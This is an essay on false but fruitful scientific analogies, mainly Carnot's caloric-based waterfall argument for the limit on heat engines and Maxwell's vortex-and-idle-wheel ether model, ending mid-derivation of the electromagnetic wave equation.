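# False but fruitful analogies in the history of science

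## What makes an analogy false, and what makes it fruitful?

Scientists use analogies to explain or investigate a less known thing by comparing it with a familiar one. Many of these comparisons were wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists treated heat as a weightless fluid, nineteenth-century physicists filled space with a mechanical medium to carry light, and early atomic theorists sent electrons round the nucleus like planets round the sun. Scientists later gave up all three pictures but kept laws and techniques they had worked out using them. Historians and philosophers of science study such cases to learn how discoveries are made and how far a theory's success is a reason to believe it.

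In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot wanted to know the most work a steam engine could get out of heat. He assumed that heat was a fluid, caloric, that nothing could create or destroy. In *Reflections on the motive power of heat* (available in English from Project Gutenberg), he compared the engine to a waterfall. Carnot thought caloric does work as it passes from a hot furnace to a cool condenser, just as water does work as it falls. *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work* (2013) explains that the quantity of water corresponds to the quantity of caloric, the height of the fall corresponds to the difference in temperature, and all the fluid that enters at the top comes out at the bottom. Carnot was wrong on the last point, because an engine turns part of its heat into work and passes on only the rest. Others later repaired his argument, and his limit on what any engine can do still held.

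Philosophers call the waterfall the source of this analogy and the heat engine its target. They sort the features of the two using a vocabulary that the economist John Maynard Keynes started and the British philosopher Mary Hesse developed in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of the features that the source and target are known to share, and the negative analogy consists of those they are known not to share. The neutral analogy consists of the source's remaining features, which may or may not have a counterpart in the target.

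Carnot's text contains positive, negative and neutral analogies between a waterfall and a heat engine. The positive analogy is that both have a maximum power that no choice of machinery can exceed, and that this power grows with the quantity of fluid and the size of the drop. The negative analogy is that nothing in the engine literally falls, since "the height of its fall" is Carnot's name for a temperature difference. The neutral analogy is proportionality. A waterfall's power is exactly proportional to its height, but Carnot wrote that he did not know whether the same held for heat, or whether a drop from 100 to 50 degrees yielded more or less power than a drop from 50 to zero. He left the question for later in the book.

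This sorting always depends on the date. Carnot counted the conservation of the fluid among the shared features, and physicists reclassified it as a difference around 1850. An analogy is false when its users ascribe to the target a feature of the source that the target turns out to lack. Differences alone do not make it false, because any two things differ somewhere, and someone who knows where they differ has made no mistake.

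### Form and stuff

Two things can share the same equations without being alike in any other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of electricity flowing through a wire and water flowing through a pipe. In Ohm's law, Δv = iR, the voltage difference Δv equals the current i times a constant resistance R. In Poiseuille's law, Δp = V̇k, the pressure difference Δp equals the volume flowing per second, V̇, times a constant k. This sameness of equations or relations is a formal analogy, and an engineer can use it to carry a solution from pipes to wires without taking a view on what electricity is. A material analogy is a sameness of stuff, parts or causes, such as the claim that a wire contains a fluid driven along by pressure.

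Hesse used "material" a little differently, to mean likenesses that people can notice before they have a theory of either thing, such as the resemblance between echoes and reflections. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) corrects the common misreading that Hesse required source and target to share a physical property, and notes that she allowed for machines built to imitate a target out of quite different materials. The line between material and formal analogies is also blurred in practice. Molinari, in *Disanalogies as a failure of De-idealization*, places analogies on a spectrum from identity to a bare match between abstract structures, and notes that things alike in their properties are also alike in form, but that the reverse is not true. Many false analogies failed materially but held formally, which is why structural realists, who think that science often gets the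 nature of things wrong but keeps the relations between them, are so interested in these analogies.

### What the user of an analogy is committed to

The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell gave the classic definition of a physical analogy in 1856, in a paper on Michael Faraday's lines of force, the lines along which a magnet or an electric charge acts. He called it a "partial similarity between the laws of one science and those of another" that lets each science illustrate the other. Bokulich, in *Maxwell, Helmholtz, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Method of Physical Analogy*, explains that he meant it as a middle path between working with bare formulas, which makes people lose sight of the phenomena, and adopting a physical hypothesis, a claim about what is really there, which tends to make them see only what fits it. Maxwell therefore pictured Faraday's lines as thin tubes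 carrying an incompressible fluid, but warned that this was "not even a hypothetical fluid", only a collection of imaginary properties. Two years later the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz used the analogy in the other direction, reasoning from electric currents to whirling fluids, and derived theorems about fluids that physicists still accept.

Whether an analogy is false depends on what its user claimed. Carnot's argument needed caloric to be real, or at least conserved, and it is neither. Maxwell did not claim in 1856 that the fluid in his analogy existed, so nobody could refute him by failing to find it.

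The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones, distinguishes analogies from models by how people assess them. People judge an analogy by how alike its source and target are, and a model by how well it makes sense of the data. Many models began as analogies and then outgrew them. A teaching aid carries the least commitment of all. Molinari remarks that the planetary atom kept its place in teaching long after it had failed as an account of the atom, but its survival there is not evidence that it was ever fruitful.

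### Three ways of being false

In some false analogies the thing that people posited does not exist. There is no caloric, and there is no mechanical ether.

In other false analogies, the target exists but lacks the structure of the source. Atoms are real, but their electrons do not travel along definite orbits as planets do. Physicists in the 1930s made a lot of progress by treating atomic nuclei as drops of liquid, although a nucleus contains at most a few hundred particles and a visible drop of water contains trillions of billions of molecules.

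Other analogies rest on a mistaken description of the source. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a switch that is either on or off, and engineers later built computing devices on that pattern. The devices work as intended, but living neurons turned out to be much more complicated than switches. The definition above has to be stretched to cover this case, because the device, which is the target, has the feature in question and the neuron, which is the source, lacks it. If the analogy runs from switch to brain instead, it is an ordinary false analogy.

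Falsity and fruitfulness both come in degrees. Caloric does not exist, yet heat really is conserved when no work is done, so a chemist who believed in caloric could correctly predict the temperature of a mixture of hot and cold water. Molinari uses an example from Galileo that shows how falsity can grow with scale. If every dimension of an animal tripled, the cross-section of its leg bones would grow ninefold and its weight twenty-seven times, so the bones would break unless they were disproportionately thick. Treating a large animal as an enlarged small one therefore does little harm between two breeds of dog but is badly wrong between a dog and an elephant. Molinari concludes that the success of an analogy depends on which features of the target its user wants to describe and on how rough a description will do. The fact that engines consume heat mattered a great deal for Carnot's purposes,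 but not at all for those of the chemist mixing water.

### Kinds of fruit

An analogy is fruitful when it leads to something that scientists still accept after they drop or correct the analogy. This result can be of several kinds.

| Kind of fruit | Analogy | What people kept |
|---|---|---|
| A law | Heat engine as waterfall | The limit on the efficiency of engines |
| A number | Atom as solar system | The wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines |
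| A method | Nucleus as liquid drop | A way of estimating the binding energy of nuclei |
| A tool | Neuron as switch | Artificial neural networks |
| Mathematics for another field | Atom as vortex ring | Early tables of knots |

The phrase "led to" is the difficult part of the definition, because a result can come from the same years as an analogy, and even the same paper, without depending on it. To credit the analogy, one has to find the step at which a scientist relied on it and ask whether the result could have been reached another way at the time.

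An analogy is sterile when it led to no such result in the field its users meant it for. In 1895, for example, the American astronomer Percival Lowell took the lines that Giovanni Schiaparelli had reported on Mars for artificial canals, and planetary science kept nothing of the idea. The vortex atom, Lord Kelvin's proposal that atoms are rings of whirling ether, was sterile as physics of the atom but fruitful for mathematics. These two judgments are consistent as long as one names the field each time.

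### Evidence and heuristics

Scientists use analogies in two different ways. One is as evidence, when the analogy is their reason for believing something about the target. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of its light and its sulphurous smell. He knew that points attracted the laboratory fluid. Since the two agreed wherever he could compare them, he thought points would probably attract lightning too, and asked for an experiment to test this.

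Evidence from analogy is seldom strong. The laws of gravity and of electric force have the same inverse-square form, and a physicist who knows how a hollow or solid sphere behaves under one law will expect the same behaviour under the other. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) calls this "an expectation, not a constraint", because the two laws are logically independent and the electric law needs its own experiments.

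An analogy serves as a heuristic when it helps scientists find questions, methods or hypotheses, whether or not they believe it. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the spectra of the elements for lines in the simple ratios of musical harmonics. Atoms do not work like tuning forks, and quantum theory eventually explained the spectra in a different way. The comparison still gave physicists a pattern to look for, and the pattern they found stood out because it differed from the one they expected. A false analogy is bad evidence for the feature that the target lacks, but it may still be a good heuristic.

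Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, identify a heuristic use of analogy that they call generative. Hesse had recognised a predictive purpose, where one infers a further property of the target, and a persuasive one, as when people liken the state to a father to win obedience for it. A generative analogy produces a research strategy. Their example begins in 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. No hypothesis at the time about how cells make proteins gave DNA's building blocks a systematic role. The physicist George Gamow proposed treating the matter purely as a coding problem, in which the task was to find the rule that translates a text written in four letters, the DNA bases, into one written in twenty, the amino acids that make up proteins. The analogy compares two problems and carries over a way of working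 rather than a property. For instance, one can count the possible words in a four-letter alphabet. There are 16 two-letter words, too few for twenty amino acids, and 64 three-letter words, which is enough. Scientists then devised possible codes and tested them on the computers of the day.

Ratti and Zuchowski count this as a success because it generated new research, which is a lower standard than producing a lasting result. Gamow's own codes were wrong, and Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei used biochemistry to identify the first word of the genetic code in 1961, adding artificial RNA to an extract of bacterial cells. Biologists kept the coding approach's question and its expectation that words would have at least three letters.

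### Believing and pursuing

Scientists may have good reason to work on an idea that they have little reason to believe. *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei*, by the philosopher Nyrup, illustrates this with the liquid drop model of the nucleus, which Gamow started in 1928. Gamow's early calculations of nuclear binding energy were roughly right only for the lighter elements. Ernest Rutherford nevertheless supported the work, calling the model "admittedly imperfect and speculative" but also interesting.

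One could reply that the analogy must have made the model somewhat probable, and that this was the reason for pursuing it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon took roughly that view in 1967, treating the plausibility that an analogy confers as a probability one assigns before testing. Nyrup doubts that physicists in 1930 thought the drop much likelier to be true than many rival models, and a draft of the article, *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, sets out why probability is only one consideration among several. In simplified form, the expected value of pursuing a hypothesis H is

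Pr(H) × V(true) + Pr(not H) × V(false) − C

Here Pr(H) is the current probability of H, and C is the cost of the work. V(true) is the average value of the inquiry's outcome if H is true, allowing for the chance that we reject H by mistake or learn nothing. V(false) is the corresponding average if H is false.

A more probable hypothesis is not necessarily a better one to pursue. Suppose a hypothesis is easy to refute and hard to confirm, so that pursuing it has a value of 1 if it is true and 5 if it is false, at a cost of 1. The expected value of pursuing it is 2 if its probability is one half, but 3.2 if its probability is one fifth. An analogy might therefore justify work on a hypothesis by reducing the cost of the work or making the answer more interesting, without changing the hypothesis's probability. Nyrup's explanation for the liquid drop is that physicists already understood the mathematics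 of drops and could transfer it to the nucleus. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, likewise explain pursuit-worthiness, how far an idea deserves work now, as a balance of benefits against costs.

The formula is hard to apply because scientists rarely know the values or the chances in advance. It does imply that we cannot judge a scientist's decision to use an analogy by whether the analogy proved false or fruitful, because the scientist had to decide before knowing either.

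## How did Carnot find the limit on heat engines by treating heat as a fluid?

When Carnot began to study engines, most chemists and physicists thought heat was an indestructible fluid called caloric. A body that took in caloric usually grew hotter. If its temperature did not change, as when ice melted, they called the caloric latent. The theory agreed with heat measurements made with calorimeters, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had used it to correct the calculated speed of sound. But it had trouble explaining friction, which seemed to produce heat without end.

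Steam was driving British industry, but engineers still worked on their engines "almost by chance". Carnot wanted to find a limit on the work an engine could do, and to learn whether air or alcohol vapour might yield more than steam. He thought that caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, did its work in passing from furnace to condenser, which meant that an engine needed a cold body as much as a hot one.

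### The argument from perpetual motion

Carnot imagined a furnace and a refrigerator, each so large that its temperature never changes. An engine boils water at the furnace's temperature, lets the steam expand until it has cooled to the refrigerator's temperature, and condenses it there. This moves some caloric from hot to cold and does some work. Every stage can also run backwards, so the same amount of work can carry the same amount of caloric back to the furnace.

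If someone built a better engine, which got more work out of the same caloric, part of its work could drive Carnot's engine backwards and return all the caloric to the furnace. The furnace and refrigerator would be as they were at the start, yet some work would be left over. Repeating the operation would give unlimited work from nothing, which Carnot rejected as contrary to "the laws of mechanics and of sound physics". So no engine can get more work than a reversible one from the same caloric. Two reversible engines must also yield the same amount of work, whatever substance they run on, because otherwise the better one could drive the worse one backwards. The most work that a given quantity of caloric can yield therefore depends only on the two temperatures.

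Carnot saw a gap in this proof. The condensed water is cold, and reheating it by direct contact with the furnace wastes some of the available work. He therefore gave a second proof, with air in a cylinder as the working substance. Physicists now call its sequence of operations the Carnot cycle:

1. The air touches the furnace and expands, drawing in caloric at the furnace's temperature.
2. Insulated from both bodies, the air expands further and cools to the refrigerator's temperature.
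3. The air touches the refrigerator while the piston compresses it, and it gives up caloric at that temperature.
4. Insulated again, the air warms under further compression until it reaches the furnace's temperature.

The air is hotter while it expands than while it is compressed, so it does more work expanding than is needed to compress it, and the difference is the engine's work. Bodies at noticeably different temperatures never touch during the cycle. Carnot made this the test of a perfect engine because caloric that flows directly from hot to cold does no work.

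In a footnote to his description of the air cycle, Carnot assumes that caloric is conserved, so that when a body returns to its original state, the heat it absorbed along the way exactly balances the heat it released. Denying this, he wrote, would "overthrow the whole theory of heat". The assumption is wrong, and his proof relies on it at one step, where he concludes that an engine that returns all the caloric to the furnace has also left the refrigerator unchanged.

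### A second analogy, from father to son

Carnot compares heat engines to a waterfall after his first proof, to illustrate its result, so the comparison probably did not give him the proof's central idea, an engine that can run backwards. Norton (2022), in *How analogy helped create the new science of thermodynamics*, traces this idea instead to an analogy with the theory of machines that Carnot's father Lazare published in 1783.

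Lazare Carnot wanted one theory for all machines, whether levers, winches or water wheels. He supposed that they consist of hard bodies that do not rebound when they collide. In such collisions some "living force", the mass of a body times the square of its speed, disappears. If W is a body's speed before a collision, V its speed afterwards and U the speed it loses (with directions taken into account), then, summing over all the bodies,

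Σ mW² = Σ mV² + Σ mU²

The last term is the loss. If N small collisions, each removing U/N of speed, replace a single large one, the total loss is 1/N as great. Lazare concluded that an efficient machine must avoid shocks and change its motion by imperceptible degrees. He also singled out movements that could equally well happen in the opposite direction. One example is a winch on which a light weight, hanging from a large wheel, raises a heavy weight hanging from a thin cylinder, with both cords taut throughout.

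Sadi Carnot's perfect engine follows the same pattern, with jumps in temperature in place of shocks. Norton thinks the example of Sadi's father, Lazare, also explains why Sadi looked for a general theory. A standard handbook of the time, Thomas Tredgold's *The Steam Engine* (1827), covered boilers, furnaces and steam passages one by one. Sadi instead set out to match the "complete theory" that already existed for machines driven by animals, wind or water. Norton reads this as a description of Lazare's book.

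The case for his father's influence is circumstantial, because Sadi did not name Lazare's theory as a model, and Norton accepts that nobody can know what Sadi would have done without it. Müller, in *What Carnot's Father Taught His Son About Thermodynamics*, also sees the father's influence but emphasizes Lazare's study of waterwheels. Still, Sadi's method closely resembles his father's, and this resemblance accounts for the part of the proof that the waterfall analogy does not explain.

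Physicists eventually abandoned Lazare's physics. In the nineteenth century they explained gases by molecules that rebound perfectly, since molecules that lost motion at every collision would soon stop behaving as a gas. Norton argues that Lazare's mistake was useful to Sadi, who could have learned little about waste from a theory in which collisions waste nothing. But he also shows that the analogy does not depend on the mistake. If friction grows in proportion to speed, the energy it wastes over a fixed distance also shrinks towards zero as the machine slows down. Sadi needed a theory of how machines waste motion, and real machines do waste it, whatever their smallest parts are like.

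The likeness fails in one respect, because a perfectly balanced winch without friction can keep turning at a steady speed, while heat does not flow between bodies at equal temperatures. Sadi's perfect engine is therefore only a limit that real engines can approach. He knew that some temperature difference was necessary, but argued that it could be as small as one liked, like the vanishing quantities of calculus.

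### How far does the fall go?

Carnot later returned to a question he had left open in the waterfall passage, whether work is proportional to the fall in temperature. He compared two ways of turning cold, dense air into hot, thin air, which were heating it and then letting it expand, or letting it expand and then heating it. If caloric is conserved, both routes must take the same total heat. Experiments by François Delaroche and Jacques-Étienne Bérard seemed to show that thin air needs slightly more heat per degree than dense air. Air that expands first therefore needs more heat to warm it, so it must take in less while expanding. From this Carnot inferred that the same work takes less caloric at low temperatures, so a given quantity of caloric does more work the lower on the temperature scale it falls.

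Carnot was right that the same fall in temperature yields more work at lower temperatures. By the modern formula, 1,000 J of heat drawn at 100°C yields at most 134 J of work if the refrigerator is at 50°C, while 1,000 J drawn at 50°C yields up to 155 J if the refrigerator is at 0°C. He reached this conclusion from two false premises whose errors cancelled. He assumed that the two routes take in the same amount of heat, but they take in different amounts because the air does different amounts of work along them. He also assumed that the heat capacity of air depends on its density, which is hardly true at ordinary pressures. With better measurements, the conservation of caloric would have led him to conclude that work is exactly proportional to the fall in temperature, which is false for heat.

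Carnot's numerical estimates were better than his treatment of heat as a fluid suggests. For 1,000 units of heat falling from 100°C to 99°C in a steam engine, he calculated enough work to lift 1.112 cubic metres of water by one metre, where the modern formula gives about 1.14. At about 78°C, he found 1.230 for alcohol vapour and 1.212 for steam, close enough to support his claim that the substance makes no difference.

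### Ice under pressure

Carnot's book attracted little notice at first. In 1834 the engineer Émile Clapeyron restated its argument in equations and diagrams, plotting the pressure in the cylinder against the volume so that the area inside the resulting loop represents the work. In 1848 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used Carnot's result to define an absolute scale of temperature. The maximum work depends only on the temperatures, so it can be used to measure them without relying on the properties of mercury or air.

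The theory's most striking success came a year later, while both Clapeyron's version and William Thomson's still treated heat as conserved. William had noticed that, on Carnot's principles, water at 0°C could be turned into ice without any work, because moving heat between bodies at the same temperature requires none. His brother James, an engineer, pointed out that water expands when it freezes and can push a piston, so this process would produce work from nothing. James concluded in *Theoretical Considerations on the Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing Point* (1849) that water under pressure must freeze below 0°C. Ice that pushes against a load then forms at a lower temperature, and raising the heat back to 0°C uses up the work gained.

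He calculated the size of the effect by imagining an engine that runs on ice and water. A cubic foot of water takes up 0.087 cubic feet more when it freezes, so a cycle against an extra pressure of p pounds per square foot yields 0.087p foot-pounds of work. Over the same cycle, 4,925 units of heat fall through t degrees, where a unit is the heat that warms a pound of water by 1°C. William's tables, based on measurements of steam, gave 4.97 foot-pounds of work per unit per degree. The two expressions for the work must be equal:

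4,925 × 4.97 × t = 0.087 × p

One extra atmosphere of pressure is 2,120 pounds per square foot, so the freezing point of water should fall by 0.0075°C. Nobody had reported such an effect, and James remarked that it was small enough for every experimenter to have missed it.

William tested the prediction with a thermometer filled with ether, sealed inside a glass tube to shield it from the pressure and surrounded by ice and water in a compression vessel. Thomson, in *The effect of pressure in lowering the freezing-point of water experimentally demonstrated* (1850), reported these results:

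| Extra pressure | Predicted fall | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 atmospheres | 0.109°F | 0.106°F |
| 16.8 atmospheres | 0.227°F | 0.232°F |

Thomson suspected that the close agreement was partly due to chance, since his pressure gauge and temperature scale were both rough. He said so in *William Thomson to Faraday 10 January 1850*, a letter he wrote on the day the experiment first worked. By 1880 physicists trusted the effect enough that Dewar, in *On the Lowering of the Freezing-Point of Water by Pressure*, proposed using it as a severe test of a pressure gauge.

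James had noted that his calculation assumed "the perfect conservation of heat". This assumption was wrong, but it made almost no difference because the two temperatures in his engine were so close. An engine working across 0.0075 degrees near the freezing point turns only about three parts in 100,000 of its heat into work, so it rejects almost as much heat as it absorbs. The prediction came from Carnot's theory and tested his claim that work requires a fall in temperature, but it did not test whether caloric exists.

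### The repair

By then there was strong evidence that heat is not conserved. In the 1840s, James Joule had shown that stirring a liquid warms it and that moving a conductor near a magnet produces heat. William Thomson acknowledged in 1849 that these results seemed to overturn the old view, but he kept Carnot's axiom for the time being because he knew of no process in which heat disappeared and left only work behind.

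In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius separated the two parts of Carnot's theory. He kept the claim that the maximum work depends only on the temperatures, and dropped the claim that all the heat reaches the refrigerator. Suppose an engine draws 1,000 J from a furnace at 500 K, with a refrigerator at 300 K (K stands for kelvin, a degree counted from absolute zero). The most work it can do is

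1,000 × (1 − 300/500) = 400 J

and it rejects the remaining 600 J. Caloric theory has all 1,000 J arriving at the refrigerator in addition to the 400 J of work, which makes 1,400 J out for 1,000 J in.

The change damages Carnot's proof. Take a supposedly better engine that gets 500 J of work from the same 1,000 J, and let it drive the reversible engine backwards. Over one cycle of the pair, the accounts are as follows:

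| | If heat is conserved | If heat can become work |
|---|---|---|
| Furnace | No change | No change |
| Refrigerator | No change | Loses 100 J |
| Work left over | 100 J | 100 J |

The work comes from nothing in the left-hand column, but from the refrigerator's heat in the right-hand column. Energy is conserved in the second case, so the ban on perpetual motion no longer excludes the better engine. Physicists had to add a new principle, the second law of thermodynamics. Clausius's version is that heat does not pass by itself from a colder to a hotter body. Thomson's, from 1851, is that no engine can obtain work merely by cooling something below the temperature of its coldest surroundings. Either version excludes the better engine, and the rest of Carnot's argument still holds.

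Carnot's cycle needed less repair than Thomson believed. In an 1881 note to his own account of the theory, Thomson identified one instruction that depended on caloric, to compress the substance until the refrigerator had received as much heat as the furnace gave out. He attributed the assumption to Carnot. But the steps Carnot himself described work whether or not heat is a fluid. The insulated air warms under compression until it reaches the furnace's temperature, then expands in contact with the furnace to its earlier volume.

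### What really falls

The waterfall can be saved as well, if something other than heat takes the place of the water. In 1865 Clausius defined entropy so that a body which takes in heat reversibly gains entropy equal to the heat divided by the absolute temperature. The furnace in the example gives up 1,000/500 = 2 J/K of entropy, and the refrigerator receives 600/300 = 2 J/K. The same amount goes in at the top and comes out at the bottom, and its fall of 200 K gives

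2 J/K × 200 K = 400 J

which is exactly the work. The 600 J that reaches the refrigerator resembles the energy that water still has at the foot of a waterfall because it could fall further. Clausius gave up Carnot's comparison, according to the science writer Paul Sen, quoted in *heat engines are like water mills*, because the water in a mill does not itself turn into work. With entropy as the fluid, that objection disappears. So does the puzzle about proportionality, since 2 J/K of entropy does 100 J of work whether it falls from 100°C to 50°C or from 50°C to zero.

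Still, Carnot had not discovered entropy under another name, because he measured caloric with a calorimeter, which measures heat. Entropy is also conserved only in perfect engines. If 1,000 J passes by direct contact from the furnace to the refrigerator, 2 J/K of entropy leaves the furnace but 3.3 J/K arrives, as though water had appeared halfway down the falls. Caloric theorists expected one fluid to be conserved both when hot and cold water mix and when an engine runs, but no single quantity is conserved in both.

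### Did caloric help?

There is good evidence that treating heat as a fluid helped Carnot find the limit, and some of it comes from Carnot himself. In private notes that his family published decades after his death, he gave up caloric, the supposed heat fluid, and argued that heat is motion. He estimated how much heat an engine destroys in producing a given amount of work, and his figure was about 15 per cent above the modern one. But he then found it hard to explain why an engine needs a cold body, and asked whether all the heat could be converted into work with none reaching the cold body. He could not answer this question, which the second law of thermodynamics later settled. Norton, who thinks that these notes may predate Carnot's book, calls caloric a "fortuitous error", because a fluid that cannot be destroyed has to go somewhere, so the theory included a cold body from the start.

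The newsletter post *age of invention counting caloric* argues that treating heat as a fluid gave Carnot something close to the conservation of energy. That seems too generous, because his engine would put out 1,400 J for every 1,000 J it took in. He needed only the narrower rule that work cannot come from nothing.

The error was also hard to see in the engines of the time. Carnot calculated in his notes that an engine doing 20 units of work per kilogram of coal would destroy less than 1 per cent of the heat. By the same calculation, even the exceptional Cornish engine he cited, which did 195 units, would have destroyed only about 7.5 per cent.

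Caloric also misled Carnot about the heat capacity of air. He used it to derive a law that heat capacity rises steadily as the air gets thinner, which it does not, and he printed a table in which it varies more than elevenfold between high and low pressure. He had noticed that air absorbs more heat when it expands hot than it gives up when compressed cold. Because he assumed that heat is conserved, he could not explain the difference as heat converted into work, so he attributed it to a change in heat capacity.

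The theory that heat is a conserved fluid, called caloric, deserves some credit for Carnot's limit on heat engines, mostly because it implied that an engine needs a cold body as well as a hot one, and because it let him derive the limit without the second law of thermodynamics, which nobody had yet formulated. He was lucky that a perfect engine does conserve something, though it is entropy rather than heat. The idea of the reversible engine, which physicists kept when they abandoned caloric, owes more to his father Lazare's work on machines.

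## Did Maxwell's mechanical ether lead him to his equations?

In 1861, five years after comparing Faraday's lines of force to an imaginary fluid, Maxwell proposed a more elaborate picture in which spinning cells and tiny wheels fill all of space. He again warned his readers not to take it literally. While working on that picture, he added a new term to the laws of electricity and magnetism and concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. Physicists still accept both results, but have given up the cells, the wheels and the ether, the supposed carrier of light. Historians disagree about whether the mechanical picture led Maxwell to his results or he succeeded in spite of it.

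### The fluid of 1856

Maxwell presented *On Faraday's Lines of Force* in two parts, in December 1855 and February 1856. He wanted a mathematical version of Faraday's idea that electric and magnetic forces act through the space between bodies. The leading alternative was the German physicist Wilhelm Weber's theory, in which particles of electricity act on each other directly at a distance, with a force that depends partly on their relative speed. Maxwell admired Weber's theory, and in *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865) he still called it "exceedingly ingenious".

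The flow of the imaginary fluid has the same pattern as electric and magnetic forces. Fluid that streams out of a point in all directions slows as it spreads, because the same amount has to cross larger and larger spheres. At twice the distance the sphere has four times the area, so the fluid moves a quarter as fast. The force of an electric charge weakens in the same proportion. Magnetic lines have no starting point, so the fluid that represents them is never created or destroyed.

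Longair (2015), in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*, rewrites Maxwell's paper in modern notation and finds that Maxwell already had an incomplete version of his equations. The gap was in André-Marie Ampère's law for the magnetic field around a current. This law is consistent only if currents flow in closed loops, and Maxwell noted that Ampère had experimented only on such currents. Maxwell also lacked a physical picture of induction, in which a changing magnetic field drives a current through a nearby wire. He could describe the state of space responsible for it only with "mere symbols".

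### Vortices and idle wheels

Maxwell tried to supply the missing mechanical picture in "On Physical Lines of Force" (1861–62), which W. D. Niven later reprinted in *The Scientific Papers of James Clerk Maxwell* (1890). He took a clue from Faraday's discovery that a magnetic field can rotate the direction in which light vibrates (its polarization) as it passes through glass. William Thomson had seen this as a sign that magnetism involves rotation.

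Maxwell supposed that space is full of cells that spin around the magnetic lines, faster where the field is stronger. A spinning cell bulges at its middle and shortens along its axis, as the earth does. Rows of these cells therefore pull along the magnetic lines and push neighbouring lines apart. Faraday had already inferred both forces from the behaviour of magnets.

The difficulty was friction, because when two neighbouring cells spin in the same direction, their surfaces move in opposite directions where they touch. Engineers solve this problem by putting a small idle wheel between two larger ones, so that both can turn the same way. Maxwell put a layer of small round particles between the cells to do the same job, and wrote that these particles "play the part of electricity".

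An idle wheel between two cells that spin equally fast turns in place. If one cell spins faster than the other, it carries the wheel along. In a wire, the wheels can move from cell to cell, and their flow is an electric current. A current therefore occurs where neighbouring cells spin at different speeds, which is Ampère's law in mechanical form.

The model also has a mechanism for induction. When a current starts in one of two parallel wires, the moving wheels set the cells around the wire spinning, and the spin spreads outwards layer by layer. When it reaches the second wire, the cells on the near side begin to spin while those on the far side are still at rest. This difference drives the wheels in the second wire backwards, producing a brief current opposite to the one in the first. Once the cells on both sides spin equally fast, the wheels turn on the spot again and the current stops.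 A steady current in the first wire therefore induces no current in the second, as Faraday had found.

In an insulator, the wheels cannot leave the surfaces of their cells. An electric force pushes the wheels sideways, and they drag the surfaces along, distorting the elastic cells, which spring back when the force stops. Where an insulator meets a metal, wheels pile up at the boundary because the cells are distorted on only one side.

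| In the model | In electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|
| Spin of the cells | Magnetic field |
| Wheels travelling through a conductor | Electric current |
| Elastic distortion of the cells | Electric field |
| Surplus of wheels where a conductor meets an insulator | Charge on the conductor |

Chalmers (2001) points out in *Maxwell, Mechanism, and the Nature of Electricity* that the wheels in Maxwell's model, though easy to mistake for electrons, carry no charge and exert no electric force on each other. Charged bodies in the model attract or repel each other because the cells between them are distorted.

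### Displacement and the speed of light

Maxwell called the shift of electricity in an insulator the electric displacement, and found it proportional to the force that causes it. If the force is changing, the wheels are moving, and moving wheels are a current. He therefore added a term to Ampère's law. In modern symbols the result is

curl B = 4πJ + (1/v²) ∂E/∂t

Here B is the magnetic field, and its curl measures how strongly it circulates around a point. J is the ordinary current, and E is the electric field. The constant v depends on the stiffness of the cells. Physicists call the last term the displacement current.

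A battery charging two metal plates with air between them shows why Ampère's law needs the extra term. Current flows through the wires, but no electricity crosses the gap. The law relates the magnetic field along a loop around one of the wires to the current through any surface that has the loop as its edge. A flat surface cuts the wire and has current through it, but one that bulges out and passes between the plates has none, so the old law gives two different answers for the same field. With the extra term, the growing electric field between the plates contributes as much as the current in the wire, and the two answers agree.

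Physicists can also measure the constant v without the model. They can define a unit of charge by the force between charges at rest (the electrostatic unit) or by the magnetic effect of a current (the electromagnetic unit). Maxwell showed that v is the number of electrostatic units in one electromagnetic unit, and this number has the dimensions of a speed. Weber and his colleague Rudolf Kohlrausch had already measured it. Weber imagined a current as two equal streams of opposite charge, so they published half of v, 155,370 km/s, and Maxwell doubled it.

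Since the cells were elastic and had mass, a sideways shake had to travel through them as a wave, as it does through a jelly. The speed of such a wave is the square root of the ratio of stiffness to density. Maxwell derived the density of the cells from magnetism and their stiffness from electricity, and found that in air the speed should equal v.

| Quantity | km/s |
|---|---|
| v, from Weber and Kohlrausch | 310,740 |
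| Speed of light, measured by Hippolyte Fizeau in 1849 | 314,858 |
| Speed of light, measured by Léon Foucault and cited by Maxwell in 1865 | 298,000 |
| Speed of light, modern value | 299,792 |

Maxwell's wave speed was 1.3 per cent below Fizeau's speed of light, and he wrote that "we can scarcely avoid the inference" that light consists of waves in the medium that causes electricity and magnetism. The close match was partly luck, because both figures were a few per cent too high. Maxwell's wave speed differed from Foucault's more accurate speed of light by about 4 per cent. In a footnote, Maxwell mentioned an astronomy manual whose version of Fizeau's result differed from Maxwell's wave speed by only 30 miles per second, but he used the version that matched less closely for his comparison.

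An insulator between two charged plates lets them hold more charge. Maxwell also deduced in the paper that, for non-magnetic materials, the factor of increase should be the square of the refractive index, which measures how much the material slows light. Physicists still accept this relation as long as both quantities refer to the same frequency.

### The theory without the wheels

In December 1861, before the second half of the vortex paper appeared, Maxwell told his friend H. R. Droop that he was trying to express everything known about electromagnetism "without the aid of hypothesis". The result was the 1865 paper, which sets out twenty equations in twenty unknowns. He still assumed that the space around electric and magnetic bodies contains matter in motion, but he no longer said how its parts fit together. He described displacement in terms of molecules that become positive on one side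 and negative on the other.

He could now derive light waves from the equations themselves. For a wave travelling along the x-axis through empty space, the modern version of the argument starts from two equations:

∂E/∂x = −∂B/∂t

∂B/∂x = −(1/v²) ∂E/∂t

The upper equation is Faraday's induction, in which a changing magnetic field produces an electric one. The lower equation is the displacement current, by which a changing electric field produces a magnetic one. Differentiating the upper equation by x and the lower one by t, and combining them, gives

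∂²E/∂x² = (1/v²) ∂²E/∂t²

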